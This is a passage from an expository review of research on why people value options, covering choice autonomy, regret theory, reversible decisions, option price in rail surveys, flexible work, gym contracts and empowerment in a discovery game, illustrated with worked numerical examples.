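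Leotti and Delgado (2011), in *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, found something similar in people. Participants liked cues that signaled a coming choice more than cues that signaled no choice. While they waited to choose, activity increased in circuits linking the cortex with the striatum, a region involved in processing reward. According to Grüner and Rohde, chance decided the payment, and the average payment was the same with or without the extra choice.

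This removed the material gain, but participants may still have hoped for one. A participant who suspects that one option pays more has a good reason to want to choose, even if the suspicion is wrong. The brain activity suggests that people expected something good, but it doesn't show whether they looked forward to choosing or to winning. Leotti and Delgado (2014) found that the preference for choice disappeared when the outcomes included losses. People may therefore like choosing mainly when they expect it to go well, or they may not want to feel responsible when it goes badly.

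A bias in learning could also make chosen options more attractive. In an experiment Cockburn, Collins and Frank published in 2014, people learned which symbols tended to bring rewards. Sometimes they chose a symbol freely, and sometimes they had to take the one the computer selected. They came to prefer symbols they had chosen freely over equally rewarding ones the computer had selected, but only when the symbols usually brought rewards. The researchers' explanation is that people learn more from a pleasant surprise when it follows a free choice.

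Suppose a symbol gives 1 point 80% of the time, and a person adjusts their estimate of its value a little after each result. The estimate settles around 0.80 if good and bad surprises count equally, but around 0.89 if good surprises count twice as much. In the second case, the person overvalues the symbol because of how they learned about it, and will prefer it even if they get no pleasure from choosing. Options with equal rewards therefore may not seem equally valuable to the person. Freundt and colleagues avoid this problem by stating the odds and measuring how much each participant values the lotteries.

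In *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, Mistry and Liljeholm (2016) asked whether people prefer situations in which their actions lead to different outcomes. Twenty-four students played imaginary slot machines. Two machines gave a green token 70% of the time and a red one 30% of the time, while two others gave blue tokens instead of green. Before each round of six plays, the student picked a room with two machines, either both of the same kind or one of each.

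The researchers call the difference between the available actions instrumental divergence. For two machines with outcome probabilities *P*₁ and *P*₂, it is

½ Σ *P*₁(*o*) log₂[*P*₁(*o*) / *M*(*o*)] + ½ Σ *P*₂(*o*) log₂[*P*₂(*o*) / *M*(*o*)],

where the sums run over the possible tokens *o*, and *M* is the average of the two distributions. The measure is 0 bits for two machines of the same kind. For one of each kind, it is 0.7 bits, because the red tokens contribute nothing and each machine gives its own colour 70% of the time, twice the average of 35%.

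In most rounds, green and blue tokens were worth $2 and red ones $1, so every machine paid $1.70 on average. The students still preferred the mixed rooms. But the token values sometimes changed, and students learned of a change only after committing to a room. Green tokens might stay at $2, for example, while blue fell to $1 and red rose to $3. The green machines would then pay $2.30 on average and the blue ones $1.60. A student in a mixed room could play the green machine every time and average $2.30, while a student in a matched room would average either $2.30 or $1.60, depending on the room. The mixed room therefore had instrumental option value, because it protected students against a change in token values.

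Mistry and Liljeholm suggest that the students gave up money to have distinct actions, because they showed no clear preference for a matched room even when it paid more. This comparison assumes that a student in the mixed room would use both machines equally and average $1.95. A student who played only the better machine would earn $2.30 in either room and give up nothing. The dollars were not real, but the results are what one would expect from people trying only to earn as many as possible. The researchers acknowledge that the preference might have been weaker or absent if the tokens had kept their values.

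A second experiment, with 24 more students, comes closer to removing material gain. Students could play a room themselves or have a computer alternate between its machines. They more often preferred to play themselves when the room had one machine of each kind than when both machines were the same and nothing they did could affect their earnings.

This suggests that people care less about choosing when the choice doesn't affect what happens. The lotteries in Freundt and colleagues' experiment were equally valuable to the participant but had different odds and prizes, so the choice still had a consequence. People who pay to choose between those lotteries might therefore pay nothing to choose between two envelopes with ten euros in each.

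### Keeping an option without using it

In Freundt and colleagues' experiment, the payment depends on whether the participant chooses or delegates, but both lotteries remain possible either way. The experiment therefore measures choice autonomy, the value people place on choosing for themselves. It provides little evidence about intrinsic option value, the value they place on having options available. For example, a diner might insist on ordering their own dinner without caring how long the menu is.

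In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options as outside observers. An overwhelming majority gave freedom some intrinsic value, and most ranked the sets' freedom by how many options they contained, much as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule does. But the participants were judging what was good for other people, and they might not give up anything to keep an option they wouldn't use themselves.

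A matching test would change the menu but not who chooses from it. The menu should start with at least two options. If it started with only A, adding B would give the person a choice to make as well as another option, and the experimenter couldn't tell which of these the person was paying for.

Suppose a participant values lotteries A and B equally and will choose between them in any case. The experimenter asks how much they would pay to add lottery C, which always pays 100 points less than A. Someone who wants more money would always do better to choose A over C, whatever their mood or attitude to risk. If participants understand this and still pay for C, uncertainty about their tastes can't explain it. Choice autonomy is also an unlikely explanation, because they choose for themselves with or without C.

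Some people may value an extra option only if it is attractive. A second version could therefore add lottery D, which the participant values as much as A and B, and attach a bonus of 100 points to A. If the first step measured the participant's preferences accurately enough, they will choose A with the bonus over D. Paying to include D anyway would be stronger evidence of intrinsic option value than paying to include a plainly bad option.

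The starting menu also matters. Half of the participants could begin without the extra lottery and say what they would pay to add it, while the others begin with it and say what they would pay to keep it. If only the second group would pay, that would suggest option-loss aversion. The experimenter should also show the extra lottery to everyone, marked as available or unavailable, so that nobody can save reading time by refusing it.

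Even with these precautions, an average payment of zero would not show that people are indifferent to having options. Le Lec and Tarroux found that many people value a menu less than its best item, and such people might pay to have the extra lottery removed. Their payments could cancel out those of people who like having more options, so the experimenter would need to allow negative payments and report how many people gave positive and negative amounts.

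## Regret, postponement and reversible decisions

Some people might pay to have a lottery removed because it could turn out to be the winner. A person who picks lottery A and then learns that another one paid more may feel regret, which they would have avoided if the other lottery had never been on offer. The same fear can make people want more options, because someone who can still switch has less to fear from a wrong choice. (Some models of human feedback also use the word "regret", but they mean how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best available, not a feeling.)

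### What might have been

In 1982, Bell, in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, and Loomes and Sugden, in *Regret Theory*, proposed that people judge an outcome partly by comparing it with what the rejected option would have given them. In a simple version, if the chosen option pays *x* and the rejected one would have paid *y*, the outcome is worth

*x* + *R*(*x* − *y*).

The function *R* is zero when the two payoffs are equal and negative when the rejected option would have paid more. It may be positive when the chosen option paid more, which Loomes and Sugden call rejoicing. People then choose the option with the highest average value, including regret.

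Suppose a person can take a safe payment of 10 or a gamble with a 40% chance of 25 and a 60% chance of nothing. Both pay 10 on average. Suppose also that *R* subtracts 0.02 times the square of any shortfall and adds nothing for rejoicing. A person who takes the safe payment misses out on 15 whenever the gamble would have won, so their average regret is 0.4 × 0.02 × 15² = 1.8. A person who gambles misses out on 10 whenever they lose, so their average regret is 0.6 × 0.02 × 10² = 1.2. After subtracting regret, the safe payment is worth 8.2 and the gamble 8.8, so the fear of regret makes this person gamble.

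The result depends on regret growing more than proportionally with the shortfall. If regret were proportional to the shortfall, average regret would be the same for both options, since the average shortfall is 6 either way.

### Hiding the other result

People can regret a rejected option in this way only if they find out what it would have paid. Suppose a person who takes the safe payment never learns whether the gamble would have won. The safe payment is then worth the full 10. The gamble is still worth 8.8, because someone who gambles and loses knows they could have had 10. Hiding the gamble's result therefore makes the person switch to the safe payment. Risk aversion can't explain the switch, because the payoffs and their odds haven't changed.

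Zeelenberg, Beattie and colleagues (1996), in *Consequences of regret aversion*, used this idea in experiments with a riskier and a safer gamble. Participants always learned the result of the gamble they chose. Some also expected to see the riskier gamble's result whatever they chose, and others expected to see the safer one's. People tended to choose the gamble whose result they would see anyway, so they could not compare it with the other. Curiosity would have favored the other gamble, since choosing it would have shown them both results.

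Zeelenberg and Beattie (1997), in *Consequences of Regret Aversion-2*, found that expected feedback also affected investment decisions and choices in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Expecting feedback sometimes made people take more risk. This makes sense in the ultimatum game, because a proposer who will learn the lowest acceptable offer may regret having been too generous.

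These experiments are good evidence that people anticipate regret, but participants had the same two options whatever feedback they expected, and nobody paid to keep one open. The closest link to flexibility comes from Inman and Zeelenberg's study of consumer choices, which found that expected feedback mattered more as the cost of switching rose. People seem to worry less about what they might learn when switching costs little.

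An experimenter could test whether anticipated regret explains why people pay for flexibility by varying whether they learn a lottery's result. Suppose someone holds lottery A and can buy the right to swap it within the next hour for lottery B, which they value equally. No news will arrive during that hour. If they pay as much when B's result will never be revealed as when it will, anticipated regret is unlikely to be the reason.

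### More dishes to have missed

Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, studied how regret affects the choice between menus. In Sarver's model, a diner orders before finding out what they are in the mood for, and regrets the order if another dish on the menu would have been better. The value of a menu *M* is

*V*(*M*) = max Σ *p*(*s*) × [*u*(*d*, *s*) − *K* × (best *u* on the menu under *s* − *u*(*d*, *s*))],

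where the sum runs over the possible tastes *s* and the maximum is over the dishes *d*. The number *K* is the strength of regret. A menu with one dish brings no regret, because there is nothing to compare it with.

Ida is equally likely to be in either mood, and she values the right dish at 10 and the wrong one at 4. If she orders A from the menu {A, B}, half the time she will wish she had ordered B, which would have been worth 6 more. When *K* is ½, her average regret is ½ × ½ × 6 = 1.5, so the menu is worth 7 − 1.5 = 5.5. The menu {A} is worth 7, so Ida would pay 1.5 to remove B. In the original restaurant example, she learned her mood before ordering and would have paid 3 to add B.

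Extra options can still help in Sarver's model. In one example, a beef dish is worth 3 on average, a chicken dish is worth 2.5, and a menu with both is worth 3 − *K*. Adding beef to a menu of chicken is an improvement if *K* is less than ½. But adding chicken to a menu of beef can only make it worse, and in general a combined menu is never better than the better of its two parts. This kind of regret therefore can't produce a strict preference for flexibility, though, like temptation, it can hide the value someone places on having options.

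Because regret is *K* times the shortfall, the diner orders the same dish as someone who feels no regret. With earlier theories, researchers could detect regret only when it changed what people chose from a menu, but with Sarver's they can detect it from which menu people choose. They still can't fully separate the strength of regret from uncertainty about tastes using menu choices. A diner who is fairly sure of their tastes but feels regret strongly can rank menus the same way as one who is less sure and feels it weakly.

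Regret is also hard to distinguish from temptation. Ida's menu is worth less than either dish alone, which Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation doesn't allow. But Sarver proves that if the strength of regret can vary with the diner's mood, regret produces the same menu rankings as a broader model with several temptations at once. The two models also predict the same orders, so watching what people order can't distinguish them. So the people in Coutts and Toussaert's pilot who paid to remove amounts of work they never expected to choose may have feared regret instead of temptation.

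In *Regret theory and the tyranny of choice*, Irons and Hepburn (2007) applied Loomes and Sugden's regret theory to people who search through options. They concluded that, past a certain number, more options make people who feel regret worse off.

### The same regret in both directions

A shorter menu protects Ida from regret only if she doesn't regret choosing that menu. Sarver acknowledges that a diner who picks a restaurant with only beef, and then wants chicken, might well regret the choice of restaurant. An extension of the model allows for this regret, but measuring it would require observing how people choose between sets of menus.

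Whether regret makes Ida want more or fewer options therefore depends on when she learns her mood, and on whether she can regret a dish that wasn't on the menu. With *K* at ½ throughout, her values are:

| When Ida learns her mood | Regrets a missing dish? | Value of {A} | Value of {A, B} | Payment to add B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ordering | No | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Before ordering | Yes | 5.5 | 10 | 4.5 |
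| After ordering | No | 7 | 5.5 | −1.5 |
| After ordering | Yes | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

When Ida pays 4.5, she pays 1.5 of it to avoid regret, because having both dishes saves her from wishing she had B. An observer who ignored regret would mistake that 1.5 for a stronger taste. An open option here both has instrumental value and protects against regret because news arrives while Ida can still act on it. If the news comes too late, keeping the option open only postpones the regret.

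A study of a hypothetical purchase suggests that people expect different regrets when they can change their minds. In *The effect of option choice reversibility on product option choices and regrets*, participants chose features for a new condominium, either by adding them to a basic model or removing them from a full one. Those who couldn't revise their selections expected to be more upset about making a change than about leaving things alone. Those who could revise them expected the opposite, and they chose more features and spent more.

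### Paying to wait for news

Some people pay to postpone a decision even when the news they are waiting for seems unlikely to change it. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a very cheap holiday in Hawaii. They could buy it, turn it down, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open until the day after tomorrow. Different students imagined different exam results:

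| Exam result | Buy | Don't buy | Pay $5 to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Not yet known, but due before the extended offer ends | 32% | 7% | 61% |

More than half of the students would buy the holiday at once whether they had passed or failed the exam, but most would pay to wait if they didn't yet know the result. Tversky and Shafir argue that people want a reason for what they do. A student who passed can take the holiday to celebrate, and one who failed can take it to recover, but a student who doesn't know the result has neither reason yet.

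Those who would buy after passing might not be those who would buy after failing, so the percentages alone don't show that anyone paid for news that wouldn't change their decision. Tversky and Shafir therefore asked another group what they would do after each result. About two-thirds would make the same decision either way. Tversky and Shafir point out that the remaining third, for whom the result mattered, is much smaller than the 61% who paid to wait.

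That comparison overstates the support for their explanation, because 30% of students would pay to wait even when they already knew the result. Not knowing the result raised the share by only about 31 percentage points. The third of students whose plans depended on the result could account for nearly all of that increase, if few of them would have paid to wait anyway.

The 30% may be more relevant to intrinsic option value, because they paid to keep the offer open when they had no exam result left to learn. But they could have wanted two more days for other reasons, such as to check their bank balance or ask a friend to come along. The $5 was also hypothetical, and small compared with the price of a holiday.

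The holiday result has replicated better than a related one about gambling. Tversky and Shafir also found that people would repeat a gamble if they knew they had won or lost it, but often not before they knew the result. Kühberger, Komunska and Perner failed to find this effect in 2001. In 2021, Ziano and colleagues repeated both problems online with 890 people and reproduced only the holiday result, so the preference for waiting appears to be real, whatever its cause.

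Regret can also make people wait too long. In Strack and Viefers's *Too Proud to Stop*, participants watched an offer rise and fall and could accept it at any time. They were reluctant to accept less than the best offer they had seen, even though it was gone. In *Dynamic Regret Avoidance*, Fioretti, Vostroknutov and Coricelli told people in advance whether they would see an asset's price after selling it. Those who would see it were influenced by the regret they might feel if the price rose after they sold, as well as by regret about earlier high prices. Holding on to an asset keeps the option to sell it, but people in these experiments may have held on because selling would make a missed opportunity final.

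### Choices that people can take back

Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, asked whether people are happier with a choice when they can change it. They taught 64 Harvard students to take and develop photographs. Each student made two prints and had to give one up. Some heard that the rejected print would go to England straight away, while others had a few days to swap. About half of each group predicted how they would feel about the two prints four days later, and the rest reported how they felt after about three days.

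The students who made predictions thought being able to swap would make no difference. But among the 25 who reported their feelings, those who couldn't swap grew fonder of the print they had kept, compared with those who could. A similar difference remained about a week later, after the chance to swap had expired, though it then fell just short of statistical significance.

Students in this experiment knew before choosing whether their choice would be final, so those with no second chance may have chosen more carefully. In a second experiment, with 60 students, Gilbert and Ebert revealed this only after the choice. Students ranked nine art posters and chose either their third- or fourth-ranked poster to take home. They then learned either that their choice was final or that they could exchange the poster at any time in the next month. Fifteen minutes later, students with a final choice ranked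 their poster about 0.7 places higher on average than they had originally, while those who could exchange it showed no such increase. As in the first experiment, students asked to predict their rankings expected no difference.

Gilbert and Ebert described both versions of the poster study to 89 other students and asked which they would rather take part in. Of these students, 66.3% picked the version that allowed exchanges, even though students in that version had liked their posters less.

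This is only modest evidence of a preference for reversible choices. The students were imagining the study, and exchanges were free, so someone who didn't care either way would lose nothing by picking the version that allowed them. The effects on liking are also uncertain, because both experiments were small (the second had 29 people reporting their feelings) and the differences barely reached statistical significance. In the poster study, 12 of the 29 had chosen the poster they ranked lower, which suggests that many had no firm preference between the two.

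### Why reversible choices might satisfy less

Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people make the best of what they can't change. Someone who is stuck with a very small sports car learns to enjoy how snug it is, while someone who can still return it keeps noticing the lack of room.

Lottie Bullens and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam looked for the mental processes behind this. Their *Keeping one's options open* (2011) found that people keep thinking about a decision they can reverse. Li, Ye and colleagues report in *Decision Reversibility and Satisfaction* (2022) that this also left people with less working memory for other things. *Reversible decisions* (2013) examined what people think about, and Li and colleagues report that a final decision brought to mind the good points of the chosen option and the bad points of the rejected one. In *How decision reversibility affects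 motivation* (2014), Bullens and colleagues proposed that reversible decisions make people relatively more concerned with avoiding bad outcomes than achieving good ones.

Their later review, *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility*, calls the evidence for lower satisfaction and greater regret after reversible decisions unequivocal. That seems too strong for Gilbert and Ebert's two small experiments, but other researchers have found similar results with different tasks. Li and colleagues asked 130 human resources students in Shanghai to pick one of three job applicants. Among the 64 who could change their decision, satisfaction fell significantly between the first rating and the last, even though only three switched.

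Li and colleagues conclude that reversible decisions make people imagine better alternatives and expect more regret, which lowers their satisfaction. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that satisfaction falls. One of their questions, whether people would regret not changing their original decision, makes little sense to someone who couldn't change it. Thinking about regret also doesn't always reduce satisfaction. *Can anticipated regret promote rationality* found that people who considered possible regret *before* choosing were more satisfied afterwards, with average ratings of about 4.5 instead of 3.8. Perhaps regret does more harm when people dwell on it after choosing.

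Hope may have a similar effect. In *Eternal Quest for the Best*, Mogilner, Shiv and Iyengar (2013) offered 87 people five gourmet chocolates, shown either together or one at a time. All five were still available when people chose. Across their experiments, people who saw options one at a time were less satisfied with their choice and less committed to it. They attribute this to hope for something better rather than regret, since people who can go back to an earlier option have little reason to regret passing it up.

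There is also some doubt about whether people reliably persuade themselves to like what they have. Gilbert and Ebert's account is close to cognitive dissonance theory, in which people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. *When replication fails* (Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) discusses the largest multi-laboratory attempt to reproduce a classic dissonance effect, in which people change their attitudes after agreeing to argue against them. The attempt failed, though possibly because participants didn't feel they had a free choice. The experiment didn't involve reversible decisions, so it is stronger evidence against the general theory than against Gilbert and Ebert's results.

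### A mistaken forecast or a value

Gilbert and Ebert regard the preference for reversible choices as partly a mistake. Their forecasters didn't foresee that the chance to swap a print would affect how much they liked it, so people who want that chance because they expect it to make them happier may be wrong. If so, someone who gives something up to keep an option open may be revealing a wrong forecast, like the diner who keeps salad on the menu but always orders steak.

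But people can have good reasons to want an option that lowers their satisfaction. A person who can still return a car has a reason to notice its faults and may judge it more accurately than an owner who has talked themselves into liking it. Reversibility can also improve the result. In *Decision reversals in sequential decision-making*, people joined cities on a map with a limited length of road. Those who could undo their moves planned less thoroughly at first but improved their routes as they went. Gilbert and Ebert's photography study was less able to detect such benefits, because the analysis left out the one student who swapped prints.

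Gilbert and Ebert also accept that people may enjoy knowing that they can change their minds, and that this pleasure may sometimes outweigh the cost. Students' liking for a print doesn't measure that pleasure, because a student could like the print a little less and still be glad to have had the choice. Gilbert and Ebert did ask students how they felt about being in their own group rather than the other, on a scale from 1 (really glad to be in their own group) to 9 (wishing they were in the other). The averages were 4.75 for those who could swap prints and 4.58 for those who couldn't. Students who could swap therefore showed no sign of enjoying the option for its own sake, or of wishing to be rid of it. With only about a dozen students in each group, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

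A better test would show people, before they choose, that being able to swap can leave them less satisfied. Experimenters could let them live with both a final choice and a reversible one, show them their own satisfaction ratings, and then ask what they would pay for the right to swap next time. People who were less satisfied with the reversible choice should pay nothing if they only want to be happier with their poster. Those who still paid might value the option itself, especially if they already knew the posters too well to learn more about them.

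Until someone runs such a test, the evidence from people's choices conflicts with the evidence from their later satisfaction. Gilbert and Ebert's students chose to be able to exchange their posters but liked them more when they couldn't. An algorithm that learned from their choices would therefore offer exchanges, while one that learned from their satisfaction would make every choice final.

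## Surveys, markets and records of behaviour outside the laboratory

Gilbert and Ebert's students did not have to give anything up if they chose the right to exchange a poster. Outside the laboratory, people pay to keep options open through taxes, lower wages and membership fees, often with far more at stake than in an experiment. But no experimenter controls what these people want or expect, so it is harder to tell why they pay.

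Economists started trying to measure such payments because of a puzzle about parks. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, considered when the public should subsidise a service that loses money. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, retell the main example. The private owner of a unique park charges each visitor the most they would pay, and still cannot cover the costs. Closing the park looks efficient only if we ignore people who might visit one day. They would also pay something to keep it open, even if they never go, but the owner has no way to charge them. Weisbrod thought the same applied to hospitals and city transport, and that this demand would matter most for services that people use rarely and unpredictably and that would be very expensive to restart after closing.

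The economist Millard Long replied that option value was nothing new, calling it "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus". Cotton Lindsay defended Weisbrod by comparing the payment to an insurance premium. Economists had to define what they were measuring to settle the matter.

### Option price and expected surplus

The option price is the most a person would pay now, whatever happens later, to keep a service available. The surplus is the most they would pay for it, beyond its ordinary price, once they know whether they need it. The expected surplus is the average surplus across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In this literature, "option value" means the option price minus the expected surplus.

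Option value in the economists' sense is much narrower than instrumental option value. Ida would pay 3 in the morning to add dish B to her menu. Her surplus from B is 6 in one mood and 0 in the other, which also averages 3, so her option value in this sense is zero. The amount people would pay in advance differs from their average surplus only when they care about risk.

Suppose a resident has 100 a month to spend and an even chance of needing the local train. If they need it and the line has closed, the inconvenience is as bad as losing 36, so their expected surplus is 18. Suppose also that a given percentage change in spending money matters equally to them however much they have. They then find two 50-50 gambles equally good if multiplying the two possible amounts gives the same result for each gamble. A second resident has the same preferences and the same odds, but will need the train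 only if they get a job in the city, which would also leave them with more to spend.

| | Worth if they need the train | Worth if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| First resident, line closed | 100 − 36 = 64 | 100 |
| First resident, pays 20 to keep it | 80 | 80 |
| Second resident, line closed | 120 − 36 = 84 | 75 |
| Second resident, pays 15 to keep it | 105 | 60 |

The first resident's option price is 20, because 80 × 80 = 64 × 100. This is 2 more than the expected surplus. The second resident's is 15, because 105 × 60 = 84 × 75. This is 3 less than the expected surplus. For the first resident, the railway works as insurance, since it removes the gap between good and bad months. The second resident pays the fee even without the city job, when money is short and the train is no use, so keeping the line widens the gap between their good and bad outcomes.

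*A Note on Option Value and the Expected Value of Consumer's Surplus* (Anderson, 1980) used this kind of reasoning to explain why, in 1972, one group of economists proved that option value could never be negative while another proved that it could have either sign. The first proof assumed that in every case a person would have the same income and, with the service available, be equally well off. The first resident meets those assumptions. Anderson points out that few real projects offer such a guarantee.

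Option value in this sense therefore measures how a payment changes someone's exposure to risk, with no separate term for a liking for options. If the second resident would pay a further 3 just to have a railway nearby, their option price would rise to 18 and their option value to zero, and an economist would conclude that the railway made no difference to their risk. Economists now generally treat the option price as the correct measure of what people would pay under uncertainty, according to the textbook chapter *Option Price and Option Value*. The option price includes every motive for paying without separating them.

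### Keeping a railway in reserve

In *Public transport option values*, Geurs (2007) tried to measure these quantities for two regional railway lines in the Netherlands. The 779 respondents lived near one of the lines and chose between packages of train services and local property taxes, some of which included closing the line. Regular passengers would pay about €20 a month to keep their line. Car users who had not taken the train in the past year, but would consider it if their car were unavailable, would pay about €12.

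Geurs then subtracted the surplus that passengers gained from their existing trips, estimated from a separate set of choices about fares. The remaining option value was €8 or €9 a month. The car users had made no trips, so Geurs set their surplus to zero and counted the whole €12 as option value.

That last step mixes expected use with the risk premium. Suppose a car owner has a one-in-five chance each month of a breakdown in which the train would save them €60 compared with a taxi. Their expected surplus is €12, so they would pay the full €12 even with no aversion to risk or liking for options. If the true chance were one in ten, expected use would explain only €6. The other €6 could come from fear of being stranded, from overestimating how often cars break down, or from intrinsic option value, and the survey answers would be the same in all three cases.

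The passengers' figure has a similar problem. They valued an ordinary trip at about 40% more than its €6 fare, a surplus of around €2.40, but a trip in an emergency could be worth far more. Kling (1993), in *An assessment of the empirical magnitude of option values for environment goods*, calculated option values from simulated data and from estimates of demand for outdoor recreation, and found them to be generally a small percentage of expected surplus. Geurs's average option value was larger than the surplus. The results are not directly comparable, because Kling considered uncertainty about prices and incomes, not about whether a car will start. Still, the gap makes it more likely that the Dutch figure includes a good deal of the value of unmeasured use.

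Some of the Dutch answers resemble option-loss aversion. Geurs (2006) found in the full survey report, *De optiewaarde van het spoor*, that residents would pay about €2 a month to double the number of trains but about €6 to prevent it from being halved. The lines ran two trains an hour, so doubling would shorten the gap between trains by 15 minutes and halving would lengthen it by 30. People would therefore pay three times as much to avoid a change that was twice as large. Convenience can explain much of the difference, and a dislike of losing trains might explain the rest.

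Johnson, Jackson and Nash (2013), in *The Wider Value of Rural Rail Provision*, tried to separate the motives by asking about them. They surveyed 223 people near two rural lines in the north of England, who chose between keeping the train and getting a replacement coach. In places with a station, users would pay £88 a year to keep the train and non-users £46. Respondents also rated how important eight considerations had been to their choices, and the researchers divided these amounts among the considerations in proportion to the ratings. Two of the eight, unexpected future use and having a backup, counted as option value. Together they came to £22 a year for users and £12 for non-users.

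These figures may reflect the questionnaire more than people's motives. If respondents had rated all eight considerations equally, option value would have received two-eighths of the total, or 25%. It received between 24% and 26% in every group. For post offices, Johnson and colleagues used five considerations, one of them about unexpected use. Option value received between 18% and 21%, again close to the 20% that equal ratings would give. A longer list of reasons for wanting a backup would probably have produced a larger option value.

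Most of the remaining considerations concerned other people, such as elderly residents and future generations. So when people pay for a public service they will never use, such as a railway, altruism is at least as likely a motive as intrinsic option value.

The surveys are more useful for deciding which lines to keep. *Option and non-use values and rail project appraisal* (Laird, Geurs and Nash, 2009) applied such estimates to five British rail schemes. The estimates mattered most where the benefits to current passengers were low and where a scheme would create or remove opportunities to commute. A planner who counts only tickets sold could close a line that residents would pay to keep, whatever their reasons.

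### Homes with several ways to travel

Survey answers about taxes are hypothetical, so some researchers look at what people actually spend. Bondemark, Johansson and Kopsch (2021), in *Accessibility and uncertainty*, analysed almost 20,000 home sales in southern Sweden. For each area, they calculated how easily residents could reach destinations overall and how much of that access would remain if they lost one way of travelling. Among homes with equally good access, those in areas that relied less on a single mode of transport sold for more. One extra point on a 100-point index was associated with prices about 2% higher for apartments and 1.7% higher for houses.

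Bondemark and colleagues interpret this mainly as a premium that households pay to protect themselves against uncertainty. They acknowledge that people might also simply like variety, and that their data can't show which reason matters more. Ordinary use could produce the same prices, for example if one partner drives to work and the other takes the train. So could other features of well-connected neighbourhoods that buyers like but the model leaves out. The areas with the most varied transport are mostly urban, and cities have other attractions.

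### Flexible hours

Job choices are a closer equivalent of the menu experiments, because a job that lets workers choose their own hours includes the standard nine-to-five schedule as one of its options. In *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, Mas and Pallais (2017) offered applicants to a national call centre a choice between a standard job and one with a different arrangement, and varied the wages at random.

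Most applicants would give up nothing to choose their own schedule, although a minority valued it highly. This is some of the best field evidence against a strong and widespread taste for keeping options open for its own sake, because someone with that taste should pay for flexibility even if they plan to work nine to five. It doesn't rule out a weak taste, or one offset by the effort of planning a schedule.

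Mas and Pallais found that, on average, job applicants would give up 8% of their wages for the option to work from home, and 20% to avoid a job in which the employer set their hours at short notice. They attribute most of the 20% to a dislike of working evenings and weekends, rather than a dislike of having the employer decide. For a worker on $500 a week, 20% is $100. Of that, $80 might be for free evenings and $20 for being able to plan childcare, or the $20 might reflect resentment at having someone else decide. The worker would turn down the same jobs either way, so those choices can't show which explanation is right.

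Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Flexible Work*, used the hours that Uber drivers worked to estimate how the lowest pay they would accept changed from hour to hour. They concluded that drivers gained more than twice as much from their work as they would under less flexible arrangements. To see how flexibility can double the gain, suppose driving pays $20 an hour, and an hour of a driver's time is equally likely to be worth $10 or $25 to them. A driver who must work every hour gains an average of $20 − $17.50 = $2.50 an hour. One who can stay at home when their time is worth $25 gains $10 half the time, an average of $5 an hour.

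All of this gain is instrumental, and the method could not have detected any other kind. A driver who enjoys being free to choose has that pleasure whether they drive at three o'clock or stay at home, so it doesn't affect the decision. Two drivers could therefore work identical hours even if one would accept much lower pay to keep the freedom. Only a choice between flexible and fixed jobs, like the one Mas and Pallais offered, could reveal this difference.

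### Paying for a gym and staying at home

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) tracked the contract choices and attendance of 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, which cost them over $17 a visit. They could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit.

Someone who goes to the gym 4.3 times a month would pay $43 with the pass, at $10 a visit, so they overpay by $27 with the $70 flat fee. Uncertainty about how often they will go doesn't explain this, because the cost of the pass depends only on the average number of visits. Intrinsic option value isn't a natural explanation either, since a person with a pass can also visit whenever they like. Some people may want the flat fee because it makes each extra visit free, which encourages them to exercise.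 The simplest explanation is that members overestimate how often they will go. The flat fee is cheaper for anyone who goes more than seven times a month, and people the researchers surveyed expected to go about 9.5 times.

The right to cancel is a better test of whether people pay to keep an option open. Gym members on monthly contracts paid higher fees than those who committed for a year, in return for being able to leave at any time. Yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year, and those who did cancel had typically stopped going more than two months earlier.

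Many of these members paid for the right to cancel but didn't use it, perhaps because they valued being free to leave. They may also have thought they were likely to move house, or expected to cancel promptly and then put it off. DellaVigna and Malmendier favour overconfidence, which explains both the unused visits and the late cancellations. A liking for open options explains only the choice of contract, because someone who has stopped going could cancel and rejoin later, so they don't need to keep paying to preserve that option. But a mixture of overconfidence and a liking for open options would fit the records equally well.

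### Making things that make more things

In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle and colleagues (2023) analysed the choices of 29,493 players of the online game *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with four elements and combine them in pairs to discover up to 720 objects. Water and earth, for example, make mud. Players tried the combinations that seemed most likely to work, but they also favoured objects that would let them create many others.

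The researchers describe this as a drive for empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect its future states. If *A* is the action or sequence of actions that the agent takes and *S*′ is the state that follows, empowerment is

max *I*(*A*; *S*′),

where *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits that the resulting state reveals about the action. The maximum is over all the ways of distributing probability among the actions. If every action has a certain and different result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. A room with four doors to four different places has an empowerment of 2 bits, and locking two of the doors reduces it to 1. If all four doors lead to the same corridor, it is zero.

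Mistry and Liljeholm's instrumental divergence is the same mutual information when the agent uses both slot machines equally often. Like counting options, empowerment ignores how good the reachable states are. In the alchemy game, it is enough to use a simpler version of empowerment that counts how many new objects a given object can help to make.

The aim of the game is to discover objects, and an object with many uses helps a player discover more of them. A player who cares only about the final total can therefore seem to be seeking empowerment, which Brändle and colleagues call an intrinsic motivation because no outside reward drives it. Suppose a player has six attempts left. One combination is certain to work but leads nowhere, so the other five attempts are guesses with a 10% chance each. It yields 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 discoveries on average. Another combination has a 60% chance of working.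 If it works, all five later attempts succeed, and if it fails, they are the same 10% guesses. It yields 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 3.8 discoveries on average, so a player who wants the highest total should choose it.

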